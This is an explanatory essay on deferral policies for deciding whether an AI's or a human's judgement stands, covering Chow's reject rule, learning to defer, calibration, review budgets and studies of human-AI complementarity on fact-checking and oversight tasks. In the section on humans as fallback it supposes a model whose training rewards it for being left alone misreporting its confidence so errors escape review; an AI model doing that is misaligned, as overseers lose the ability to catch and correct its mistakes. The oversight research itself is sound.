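# Deciding who defers to whom when an AI is usually but not always stronger

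## What a deferral policy is and what changes when the AI is stronger

A deferral policy is a rule that settles, case by case, whether an AI's judgement or a human's stands. Any organisation in which both judge the same kind of case has one, even if it is unwritten. Hospitals need such rules for scans, online platforms for posts that may break their terms, and AI developers for checking what their own models produce. Overseers are the people who judge an AI's output or may overrule it. Researchers have studied these rules for decades, mostly assuming that a doubtful case should go to a person. That assumption is harder to defend once the AI is right more often than the people who check it.

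*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that could form the basis of a service for checking whether a chatbot's sentences are true. The AI searches the web, picks out evidence and labels each sentence accurate or inaccurate. People recruited online did the same job without its help. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers also ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its runs as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 0.62 or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. A manager who saw only the overall averages would miss this difference and might stop using people.

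Using the human verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Deferring to the human verdict, which is less accurate on average, added about 30 correct answers. The researchers picked the 0.62 cut-off because it was among those that did best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

### Three arrangements called "deferring"

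The word "deferral" covers arrangements that require quite different things of the people involved. In a handover, the AI passes the cases it declines to a human, who decides them and sees only those cases.

In the opposite arrangement, the human accepts the AI's answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines when this is rational if the AI is more accurate than human experts. It argues that the AI's output should count as a contributory reason, weighed along with everything else the person knows, and should not replace the person's judgement. One argument for this is that people who keep weighing evidence keep their expertise. But weighing helps only if the person can tell when their own reasons are better than the AI's. A checker who is right less often than the AI and overrules it on a hunch will usually make things worse.

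In the remaining arrangement, a separate component called a router assigns each case to the AI or to the human. The 0.62 cut-off is a very simple router. A more elaborate one can use the human's record and confidence as well as the AI's. It can choose between two finished answers, but it saves labour only if it assigns the case before the human starts work.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the field slightly differently, into assistance, where a human decides after seeing the model's output; delegation, where one party decides each case; and combination, where a formula merges both predictions. Handover and routing are both delegation in this scheme. They differ in whether the AI or something outside it chooses who decides, which matters a good deal if anyone doubts the AI's reported confidence. Combination is hard to call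 deferring, since the merged answer may be one that neither party gave.

Accuracy is evidence about whose judgement should stand in a given case, but an institution has to decide, partly on other grounds, who may change or overrule the deferral policy. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) includes the rule "Defer to People", on the grounds that users answer for what a system produces and so must be able to take full control of it. That reason holds regardless of who is more accurate. An editor at the fact-checking service could let the AI's verdict stand on 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences and still keep the power to withdraw any verdict, move the cut-off or switch the AI off. Conversely, a person may have formal authority over every case but add nothing, because they approve whatever the AI proposes. Under the same heuristic, automation should also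 not unduly sway the people in charge of it.

### Where the ideas came from

The oldest line of research concerns rejection, meaning that a classifier may decline to answer. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of them worn or blurred. Chow assigned a loss to each possible outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. An alternative was to fix the share of characters the machine could reject and minimise its errors. VisionBib's bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* lists this paper as the first appearance of rejection in classification. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimal rejection rule and relates errors to rejections. A machine that rejects more makes fewer mistakes but leaves more work undone.

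*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed. A model with this option either makes a prediction or abstains. It may have reason to abstain because the case is ambiguous, falling where the model has not captured how features relate to answers, or because the case is novel, unlike anything in its training data. The calculation usually doesn't include who handles the case after the model abstains, or how well they do.

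Learning to defer brings that person in. The AI declines in favour of a particular decision-maker, and its training takes account of how good that decision-maker is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed the idea, and Madras and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. The change to the mathematics is small. Let s be 1 when the AI passes a case on and 0 when it answers. The two approaches then minimise these totals over all cases:

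- Rejection: (1 − s) × the AI's loss + s × a fixed penalty
- Learning to defer: (1 − s) × the AI's loss + s × the human's loss

Rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the same on every example, as it would be for an oracle who never errs.

Whether a model should defer usually depends on how accurate the human is. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a type without pigment. Under rejection, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

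Training a model this way was difficult at first because the quantity of interest is hard to minimise directly, so training has to minimise a stand-in instead. According to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 found the first stand-in that is "Bayes-consistent", meaning roughly that minimising it leads, with enough data, to the best possible policy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes the two literatures by what happens after the model declines. In learning to defer, the fallback is usually a human expert whose performance the method models explicitly. Elsewhere, the system may fall back on a default ranking or hold back an automated action.

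Complementarity is the goal that a human and an AI together do better than the better of them alone, but it doesn't specify how to achieve this. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, trace its introduction in research on human-AI interaction to Bansal and colleagues in 2021. In their definition, the team's loss must be lower than both the human's and the AI's on the same cases. The fact-checking experiment meets this test because the team scored 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the better party alone. Beating only the human would not have been enough, and is easy with a strong AI. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the test is relative, so a human and an AI that both perform badly can pass it by performing slightly less badly together. The test also requires the right answers, which nobody has when the decision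 is made.

### Calibration and discrimination

At that moment a router usually has little information besides a confidence score. How useful the score is depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

An AI is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An AI that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to hand over, because it is the same for every case. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, and require the stated probability to match the average within each group. This AI meets the weakest form of that definition, in which all the cases are in a single group.

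It lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The table compares three invented AIs. Each is right on 70% of cases overall and works with a human who is right on 65% of each kind of case. The last column assumes that the service knows from past records how often each score goes with a right answer.

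| | Reported confidence | Actually right | Calibration error | AUROC | Best accuracy with the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform AI | 70% on all cases | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Sorting AI | 90% on half, 50% on half | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 77.5% |
| Overconfident AI | 99% on half, 95% on half | 90% and 50% | 27 points | 0.74 | 77.5% |

With the uniform AI, the service's best option is to ignore the human, since handing over a random half of the cases would lower accuracy to 67.5%. With the sorting AI, it hands over the half where the AI is weaker and gains 7.5 points. The overconfident AI is badly calibrated, so a rule that handed over every case scored below 65% would hand over none. But its scores rank the cases in the same order as the sorting AI's. Once the service learns that this AI is right only half the time when it reports 95% confidence, it can set the cut-off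 between 95% and 99% and get the full 7.5-point gain.

The calibration error in the table, which developers often quote, is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of cases with similar confidence scores. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a very good figure, 2.0%, for a model that chooses among listed answers. But the uniform AI has a calibration error of zero, so a buyer cannot tell from a low figure alone whether an AI's confidence scores will pick out its errors.

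In real data, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) rescaled the confidence of two commercial models on a set of oversight tasks. Calibration error over the pooled tasks fell, but discrimination did not necessarily improve; for the models' stated confidence, AUROC was 0.73 and 0.68. This is roughly as expected, because rescaling changes the confidence values but largely preserves the order of the cases.

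Even good discrimination is not enough. Suppose the human working with the sorting AI is still right 65% of the time overall, but scores 85% on the half where the AI scores 90%, and 45% on the half where it scores 50%. The AI is now better on both halves, so its confidence, with the same AUROC of 0.74, doesn't identify any cases worth handing to the human. A router has to find the cases where the human does better than the AI, and these need not be the cases where the AI does badly. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a version of this, and add that a router cannot do this perfectly when the human relies on information the system cannot observe, such as what a doctor has learned about a patient over many years.

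### When the human is no longer the safe fallback

Much of the early work assumed that doubtful cases could safely be sent to a person. A fixed penalty for rejection more or less implies this, since it treats whoever receives the cases as equally reliable on all of them. When the University of Toronto described the research of Madras and colleagues to the public, it said that an unsure algorithm could answer "I don't know" and leave the decision to a human user. Sending doubtful cases to a person was surely sensible for a machine reading blurred print in 1957.

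Jain and colleagues criticize standard learning to defer for treating humans as "static oracles". "Static" seems fair, since the original formulation treats the human as a fixed black box whose performance the system doesn't affect. "Oracle" is less fair, because besides the melanoma example, Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who was less accurate overall than the model, and reported that deferral could still help. But they did assume that the human has information the model lacks, and in their setup cases pass only from the AI to a human, whose decision is final.

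Once the AI is the stronger party, somebody has to choose the default decider, the party whose judgement stands unless a stated condition hands the case to the other. With a human default, giving the AI the decision has to be justified in each case, while with an AI default, someone has to show that people do better on some identifiable group of cases. The choice matters most when the router has little evidence about which party is better. If the fact-checking service starts to receive claims about case law, on which neither party has a record, the default decider will handle nearly all of them. The AI is seven points ahead on past averages, but those come from other kinds of sentences.

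When the AI is stronger, a human check is also not obviously worthwhile. On the 1,638 sentences above the cut-off, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. Letting people make the final decision on those sentences too would have meant about 165 fewer correct answers, more than five times the number gained by doing so on the other 280. A check that can overrule the AI is worth having only where it corrects more errors than it introduces, and the people doing it have to be paid either way.

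People also have to rely more on the AI's own confidence score. A poor score does little harm if a person judges every case independently and that verdict stands, but when the AI's answer stands unless its confidence is low, the score determines which errors anyone has a chance to catch. Shi and colleagues warn that routing by confidence may keep confidently wrong answers away from human review. In the fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them, more than half, were on sentences above the confidence cut-off, where the policy let its verdict stand. The researchers had computed the score themselves from repeated runs and found it fairly well calibrated. They would have more to worry about with a model that states its own confidence and whose training has rewarded it for being left to act alone.

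## Writing the rule that decides each case

In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers found the 0.62 cut-off by seeing which values worked well. One can also derive a rule from the losses that errors and reviews cause. For each case, one compares the expected loss if the AI's answer stands with the expected loss if it doesn't, and chooses the option with the smaller loss.

### Chow's rule

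Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining to answer costs a fixed amount c. Let q be the probability that the AI's answer to a particular case is right. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − q and declining has a loss of c, so the AI should decline when

- 1 − q > c, which is the same as q < 1 − c.

The choice on one case doesn't affect the loss on any other, so making the better choice on each case gives the lowest total loss. This is Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form, in which the classifier abstains when its expected loss from predicting on a case exceeds the loss from abstaining.

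*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The AI answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same answer as 0.96, so the AI's probabilities only have to fall on the right side of the cut-offs, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration.

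Developers still use rules of this form. Allahyar and colleagues describe one for their decision model GLiDE. An application acts on the model's answer if the model's confidence reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person. The rule does not account for how well that person performs.

In Chow's rule, c therefore has to cover both the mistakes of whoever takes over and the cost of their time. If they make more mistakes on some cases than on others, no single value of c is right for every case.

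### Adding the human's accuracy

Let h be the probability that the human would be right on this case, and k the cost of asking, measured in errors. A value of k = 0.04 means that the organisation would accept one more error to save 25 reviews. Handing the case over now has an expected loss of (1 − h) + k, so the AI should hand over when

- 1 − q > (1 − h) + k, which is the same as h − q > k.

The AI should defer only if the human is more likely to be right on this case, by enough to justify asking.

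This deferral rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy with the same information, choosing between the same two answers, has a lower expected loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves the version without a penalty for asking, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a fixed penalty. The second paper studies a smaller model that can pass cases to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same when a human replaces the larger model.

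If the human is equally accurate on every case, the rule becomes Chow's, and the AI's confidence is enough to decide which cases to hand over. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence is enough whenever it ranks the cases in the same order as the AI's lead over the other party. Relying on confidence alone can fail badly when the other party is a specialist who, like the doctor in the melanoma example, does even worse than the AI on some of the cases the AI is unsure about.

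Leaving out the human's accuracy does little harm if the human is nearly always right. But suppose the human is right on 80% of cases of every kind, and k is still 0.04. The expected loss from declining is then 0.24, with 0.20 from the human's errors and 0.04 from the review. A manager who set c to k alone would hand over every case on which the AI's chance of being right was below 96%, although handing over helps only below 76%. Handing over a case between those two figures does worse on average than letting the AI decide, and as the AI improves, more of its doubtful cases fall in that range.

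### A worked example

An organisation rarely knows q and h for individual cases, but it may know them for groups. Suppose a service has sorted its cases into three groups by how difficult they are for the AI, and that asking a human is as bad as 0.04 of an error.

| Group | Share of cases | AI right | Human right | Human's lead | Lead minus cost of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 60% | 97% | 90% | −7 points | −11 points |
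| Medium | 30% | 85% | 88% | +3 points | −1 point |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 75% | +15 points | +11 points |

The AI alone has an accuracy of 0.897. A simple policy is to hand over every group on which its accuracy is below 0.9, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.1. The human then decides the medium and hard cases, and accuracy rises to 0.921, the highest that any division of these groups can reach. Subtracting the cost of reviewing 40% of cases lowers this to 0.905. Handing over only the hard cases gives a lower accuracy, 0.912, but a better result after cost, 0.908, because the human's advantage on medium cases is too small to justify the cost of reviewing them.

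Now suppose a new version of the AI is right in 99%, 95% and 72% of cases in the three groups, while the human's accuracy stays the same.

| Who decides | Original AI: accuracy | Original AI: after cost | Improved AI: accuracy | Improved AI: after cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI on everything | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Human on hard cases | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Human on medium and hard cases | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
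| Human on everything | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.879 | 0.839 |

Asking the human is no longer worth the cost for any group. Full automation gives 0.951, and the old policy of handing over the hard cases gives 0.950 after subtracting the cost of asking. The human still does better on hard cases by three points, so the pair would still show complementarity, but the gain is slightly smaller than the cost.

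Keeping the old policy does very little damage here. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong choice raises expected loss by exactly the gap between the two options, so mistakes on nearly balanced cases do little harm. A service that treated its reviewers as flawless would do much worse. With c = 0.04, it would hand over every case where the AI is less than 96% likely to be right. With either version of the AI, those are the medium and hard cases. This policy falls short of the best one by 0.003 with the original AI and by 0.034 with the improved one. Nearly all of the larger shortfall comes from medium cases, where the service pays to replace an answer that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 88% of the time.

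### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has cost the same. In many jobs, missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, and the comparison then has to weigh each kind of error by its cost. The AI should hand over when

- (AI's chance of a miss × cost of a miss) + (AI's chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

is greater than the same sum for the human plus the cost of asking.

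Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply this to the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A classifier labels each day safe or dangerous. In their main scenario, which they chose for illustration, a missed dangerous day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. If the reviewer is flawless, a day labelled safe is worth reviewing once the chance of error passes 1 in 100. The threshold for a day labelled dangerous is 1 in 3, so no single confidence cut-off works for both labels.

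With costs this unequal, consulting someone less accurate than the AI can be worthwhile. Suppose the classifier labels a day safe and the true chance of danger is 2%. The classifier is right on 98% of such days, but letting its answer stand costs an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. Raising the alarm every time would cost more, at 0.98 × 3 = 2.94. A reviewer who is right on 85% of both safe and dangerous days costs 1 unit for the review and 0.15 × (2 + 2.94) for mistakes, a total of about 1.74. The review is worthwhile because the reviewer catches most of the dangerous days, and most of their mistakes are false alarms, which cost 3 units each rather than 100.

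A different reviewer might never raise a false alarm but miss half the dangerous days. This person is right 99% of the time, yet asking them costs 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 units, the same as not asking. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whom to consult when misses and false alarms have unequal costs. The organisation needs each party's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues assume that the reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds of day, but real reviewers may not be.

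Before paying for any review, an organisation should set the AI's decision threshold according to the costs of its errors. Allahyar and colleagues explain that a calibrated AI should answer yes once the probability of yes reaches the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. With the river's costs, that threshold is 3/103, or about 3%, but the classifier was using 50%. By the published figures, keeping the 50% threshold with no review cost about 2.6 units a day. A cost-sensitive threshold, still with no review, reduced this to 0.596. Chow's rule, with a simulated flawless reviewer checking 31% of days, reduced it to 0.416, so most of the saving required no human review.

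The reviewer's accuracy also mattered a great deal. The researchers' own rule, which estimates the risk of error from six groups of signals, had a cost of 0.567 with a flawless reviewer. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, its cost was 1.563 even after they adjusted it for the reviewer's accuracy, far higher than the cost of the automatic threshold.

How bad each kind of error is also determines whether a human's knowledge can change a decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) points out that a second opinion has no value if the organisation would act the same way whatever the opinion was. The study took five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs, and estimated how far each reading should move a classifier's probability. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a miss,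 it was right to treat a patient as ill only if the probability of illness was above 5/6. Few readings could move a case across that line, and in 18 of the 25 pairs none did. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and classifier disagreed most, 97.4% of readings had no estimated value for the decision. When the two errors were treated as equally bad, the figure was 11.2%. An organisation that sends its sharpest disagreements to a human may be wasting that person's time.

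All this assumes that someone can put a number on how bad each kind of error is. Where a mistake is irreversible, an organisation may not want to base the decision on that calculation.

### When human time is limited

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and more cases than they can check, so they have to choose which cases people review. The obvious choice is the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest.

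Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue for a different ranking in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. Given a budget of human effort, they look for the division of cases that minimises the AI's losses on the cases it decides plus the humans' losses on the rest. If every case that goes to humans gets the same amount of effort, the solution is to score each case by the human's expected loss minus the AI's, rather than by the AI's uncertainty alone. The AI takes the highest-scoring cases and humans take the lowest.

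In the three-group example the two rankings agree, because the human's lead is largest where the AI is weakest. But suppose the hard group consists of two equal halves. On claims with little published evidence, the AI is right 50% of the time and the human 55%. On claims that depend on local knowledge, the AI is right 70% of the time and the human 95%. These figures average to the same 60% and 75% as before. Out of 10,000 cases, each half contains 500, and the staff have time for 500 reviews. If they review the cases on which the AI is least sure, they check the claims with little evidence and add 25 correct answers. If they rank by expected gain, they check the claims that depend on local knowledge and add 125.

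Raghu and colleagues tested their approach on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes to decide whether a patient needs to see a specialist. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%, but doctors were more likely to be right on 5% of images. The best division of images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Assigning images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but by less. Part of the gain came from additional opinions on the harder images, which doctors had time to give because other images were automated.

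They also considered an organisation that regards an algorithm's error as worse than a doctor's. Even with a heavy penalty on the algorithm's errors, it could automate many cases, because the researchers could pick out a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors. The error rate on new images may not be exactly zero, though.

Shah and colleagues also compared ways of ranking cases for review when readers had time for only 20% of them. When misses and false alarms counted equally, ranking by expected gain raised accuracy by 16.4 points and ranking by the classifier's uncertainty raised it by 14.4. When a miss counted five times as much as a false alarm, the gains were 0.191 and 0.149 units per case. A ranking that used these weights but ignored the readers gained 0.189, so almost all of the advantage over ranking by uncertainty came from the weights. The classifier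 was weak: reviewing half the cases raised accuracy by 33 points, so it must have been wrong on at least 33% of all cases. The gains from review would be smaller with an AI that outperforms its reviewers.

The rule needs a careful definition of what counts as a gain from review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test with 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk of error and ranking by expected value of review found nearly the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of the wrong answers found by the value ranking could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with 43 for the risk ranking. The researchers had assigned the ease of correction themselves and no human reviewers took part, so this shows how the ranking works more than how much it would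 help in use. In one run, the value ranking selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because such errors are hard to correct, and overall it left more of the severe errors in place. A reviewer who can't correct an answer may still be able to withdraw it, and a score based on ease of correction leaves out that benefit.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a cap on the number of handovers leads to the same policy as some fixed penalty per handover. In the three-group example with the original AI, if the staff can judge 20% of cases, they should take all the hard cases and a third of the medium ones, for an accuracy of 0.915. One more review would go to another medium case and gain 0.03 of a correct answer. If the penalty per review is 0.04, medium cases aren't worth reviewing, and the service has more reviewers than it needs.

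With the improved AI, a human's lead on hard cases doesn't justify paying for a review. But if the service has to pay its staff anyway and they have nothing better to do, it may still make sense to have them judge the hard cases, which raises accuracy from 0.951 to 0.954. They should leave the medium and easy cases to the AI, which does better on those. A quota that requires staff to review a set share of cases can therefore lower accuracy by making them judge medium and easy cases too.

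The burden of asking an expert can also change from hour to hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes that burden depend on the queue of cases waiting for an expert, and adds a penalty for keeping cases waiting. The same case may therefore deserve a review when the queue is short but not when the reviewers are a day behind.

### What is hard to know

To apply the rule to a case, someone needs the AI's and the human's chances of being right, the harm each kind of error would do, and the burden of asking. The last two are partly a matter of judgement, but an organisation can at least choose their values openly and see how much the policy changes when those values change.

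The AI's chance of being right is hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues had to tell days with a 1% risk of error from days with a slightly lower risk, using 1,195 past records, about 98 of them errors. Their six-signal estimate ranked errors better than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but still led to higher costs than Chow's rule. The estimate is harder still for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The paper also distinguishes the chance that an agent will fail from the chance that stepping in now would change the outcome. Only the second helps an overseer decide whether to act.

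The human's chance of being right on a particular case is usually the hardest thing to estimate. An AI can easily score every case, but a person typically judges a case once, if at all. Raghu and colleagues had unusually good data, with many doctors' grades for each test image and a reference grade that doctors had agreed on after discussion. They trained one network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the algorithm's. Ranking the images by the true difference in error rates worked considerably better than ranking them by these predictions, so the first network had failed to capture a lot about the doctors. Most organisations will have to estimate the human's accuracy from much less data.

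In the three-group example, estimating the human's accuracy from 1,000 verdicts on medium cases would leave a standard error of about one point, which is as large as the margin that decides whether to ask. But small errors in this estimate may not matter much, because a wrong decision does little harm when the margin is narrow.

Averages that hide a valuable subgroup are a bigger problem. Suppose the improved AI gained 12 points on each half of the hard group, so that it is now right on 62% of the claims with little evidence and 82% of those about local matters. The human is still right on 95% of the claims about local matters, so sending just those to a human would gain the equivalent of 45 correct answers per 10,000 cases, after subtracting the cost of the reviews. Someone who knew only the group averages would miss this gain, because full automation is the best policy according to those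 averages. A finding that no group is worth sending to a human may therefore change if the cases are grouped differently.

No grouping can capture what only the human knows. Nalisnick and colleagues also assume that no one can model the human's judgements well, since otherwise a model could simply replace the human. This is a problem for the rule, because people are often most useful for what they alone know, which also makes their accuracy hard to predict.

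In such cases it may be better to ask people for their information than for their verdict. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example with four possible answers, in which the AI and the expert each see one of two clues. Each clue narrows the choice to two answers, so each party is right half the time, and so is any router that picks between them. If the expert shares their clue with the AI, the AI can use both and always be right. The deferral rule is optimal only among policies that choose one party's answer, and both answers may be poor when each party knows something the other doesn't.

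## Measuring how often people can correct the AI, and whether its confidence shows when

The deferral rule depends on how often the human would be right on a given kind of case, which few organisations know. They can find out by having the AI and their reviewers separately judge the same sample of cases, then comparing both sets of verdicts with the right answers. Handing a case to the human corrects an error if only the human is right, introduces one if only the AI is right, and doesn't affect accuracy if both are right or both are wrong. Shi and colleagues call the share of cases where only the human is right the "opportunity", and the share where only the AI is right the "risk".

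### What a perfect router could gain

Imagine a router that picks a right answer whenever either party has one. There are two ways to work out its accuracy, which is known as the oracle ceiling:

- Oracle ceiling = AI's accuracy + opportunity
- Oracle ceiling = human's accuracy + risk

This router beats the AI by the opportunity and the human by the risk, so the AI's lead over the human equals the risk minus the opportunity. The router beats the better of the two by the smaller of the risk and the opportunity. When the AI is more accurate, the smaller is the opportunity, and no router can improve on the AI by more than that.

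The opportunity depends on how much the AI's and the human's errors overlap, as well as on their accuracies. In the three-group example, the original AI was right on 60% of hard cases and the human on 75%. If the human gets everything right that the AI does, the opportunity is 15% and the risk is zero. If the two never fail on the same case, the opportunity is 40% and the risk is 25%. Handing the whole group to the human gains 15 points either way. In the second scenario, though, a router that could identify the cases where only the human is right would gain up to 40 points, so it would be worth trying to build one.

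The ceiling also counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, someone who flips a coin is right on half of the AI's errors. Pairing the coin with the fact-checking AI, which was right 87.7% of the time, would give an opportunity of about 6% and an oracle ceiling of about 94%. A router could use that opportunity only if it found cases on which the AI does worse than chance. A measured opportunity is therefore an upper limit, and a real router is likely to fall further short of it when the human's answers are less reliable.

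### Three studies in which both parties judged the same cases

Three studies have measured how well people and a language model do on the same items. Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them, so they share methods and aren't three independent tests.

The earliest is the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, first posted in October 2025. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, an online platform, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts from about 5.5 ratings per sentence were right 80.6% of the time. The gain from routing was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The researchers later returned to the same pool, whose members had more practice by then. Individual accuracy without AI help had risen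 to 82.7%, and routing with the same cut-off reached 90.3%.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether this would work on a wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 items, drawn from nine sources, included comprehension questions on long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, searchable facts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. The study used data from 420 Prolific participants, with three to five people answering each item. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

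The researchers left one source out of the routing experiments because the AI was right on 98.3% of its items. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to fit the routers and tested them on the other 952, where the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. People did better than the AI on only one of the eight remaining sources, by less than two points. That source was a set of transcripts in which an AI tutor might be pursuing a hidden aim.

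Shi and colleagues, in October 2026, focused on tasks that resemble overseeing AI. Their 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, a third of them without AI help. The researchers took the most common answer in a group of three people as the human answer and compared it with answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The human groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%.

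The table gives the joint outcomes for the two later studies. The figures from Shi and colleagues all cover the same 3,957 items and use Sonnet as the AI. Xu and colleagues report an opportunity of 8.9% and don't say which items this covers, but their per-dataset counts fit the 952 test items. The other joint outcomes follow by subtraction.

| | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
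| Items | 3,957 | 952 |
| AI right | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| Human majority right | 62.5% | 49.9% |
| Both right | 49.8% | 41.0% |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 15.5% | 27.9% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Human's share of cases where exactly one is right | 45% | 24% |

The two ceilings are almost the same, but the second would be much harder to approach. Among cases where exactly one party was right, it was the human 45% of the time in the newer study, which used Sonnet, and 24% of the time in the older one, which used GPT-5-mini. To do better than the AI alone, a router has to hand over more opportunity cases than risk cases. It must therefore be at least 1.2 times as likely to hand over a given opportunity case as a given risk case with Sonnet, and at least 3.1 times as likely with GPT-5-mini.

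In both studies, the human's and the AI's errors overlapped a good deal, presumably because some items are hard for everyone. If the errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been the human's accuracy multiplied by the AI's error rate, or 21.7% with Sonnet and 15.5% with GPT-5-mini. The actual opportunity was a little under three-fifths of that in each study.

A group of people may be a better partner for an AI than a second AI would be. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, Gemini was about as accurate as the human committees, but the oracle ceiling was 79.1% for Sonnet and people, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini. The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Some of this advantage may come from lucky guesses, which are probably more common in people's answers.

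### Why routing captured little of the opportunity

Xu and colleagues tried three routing rules on the full test set, using confidence scores rescaled to match past accuracy. One handed an item to the people if the AI's confidence was below a cut-off. Another also required the people's confidence to be above a cut-off. The third handed over an item only if the AI's confidence was below the cut-off and no higher than the people's. The best accuracy was 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone. That is four more right answers out of 952, three of them from the dataset of searchable facts. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so it can't distinguish such a small gain from none.

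The results on the AI's least confident items help explain this. The researchers picked out the tenth of each dataset on which the AI was least confident, or the fifth for the reasoning puzzles. On the 122 of these items in the test set, the AI's accuracy was 37.7% and the human majority's was 35.2%. The AI did badly on these items, but so did people. The AI's lead shrank from 19 points to 2.5, so handing all of these items to people would have lowered accuracy slightly.

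In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI's lead was much smaller, but routing still did poorly. The researchers tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of people with a model. In half of them, the people had seen AI material before answering. On average, routing was 0.3 points less accurate than the better single party, even though the researchers picked the routing rule that did best on the test items for each configuration, which overstates routing's accuracy. However, the comparison is also demanding, because it assumes the organisation knows in advance which party would do better on each dataset.

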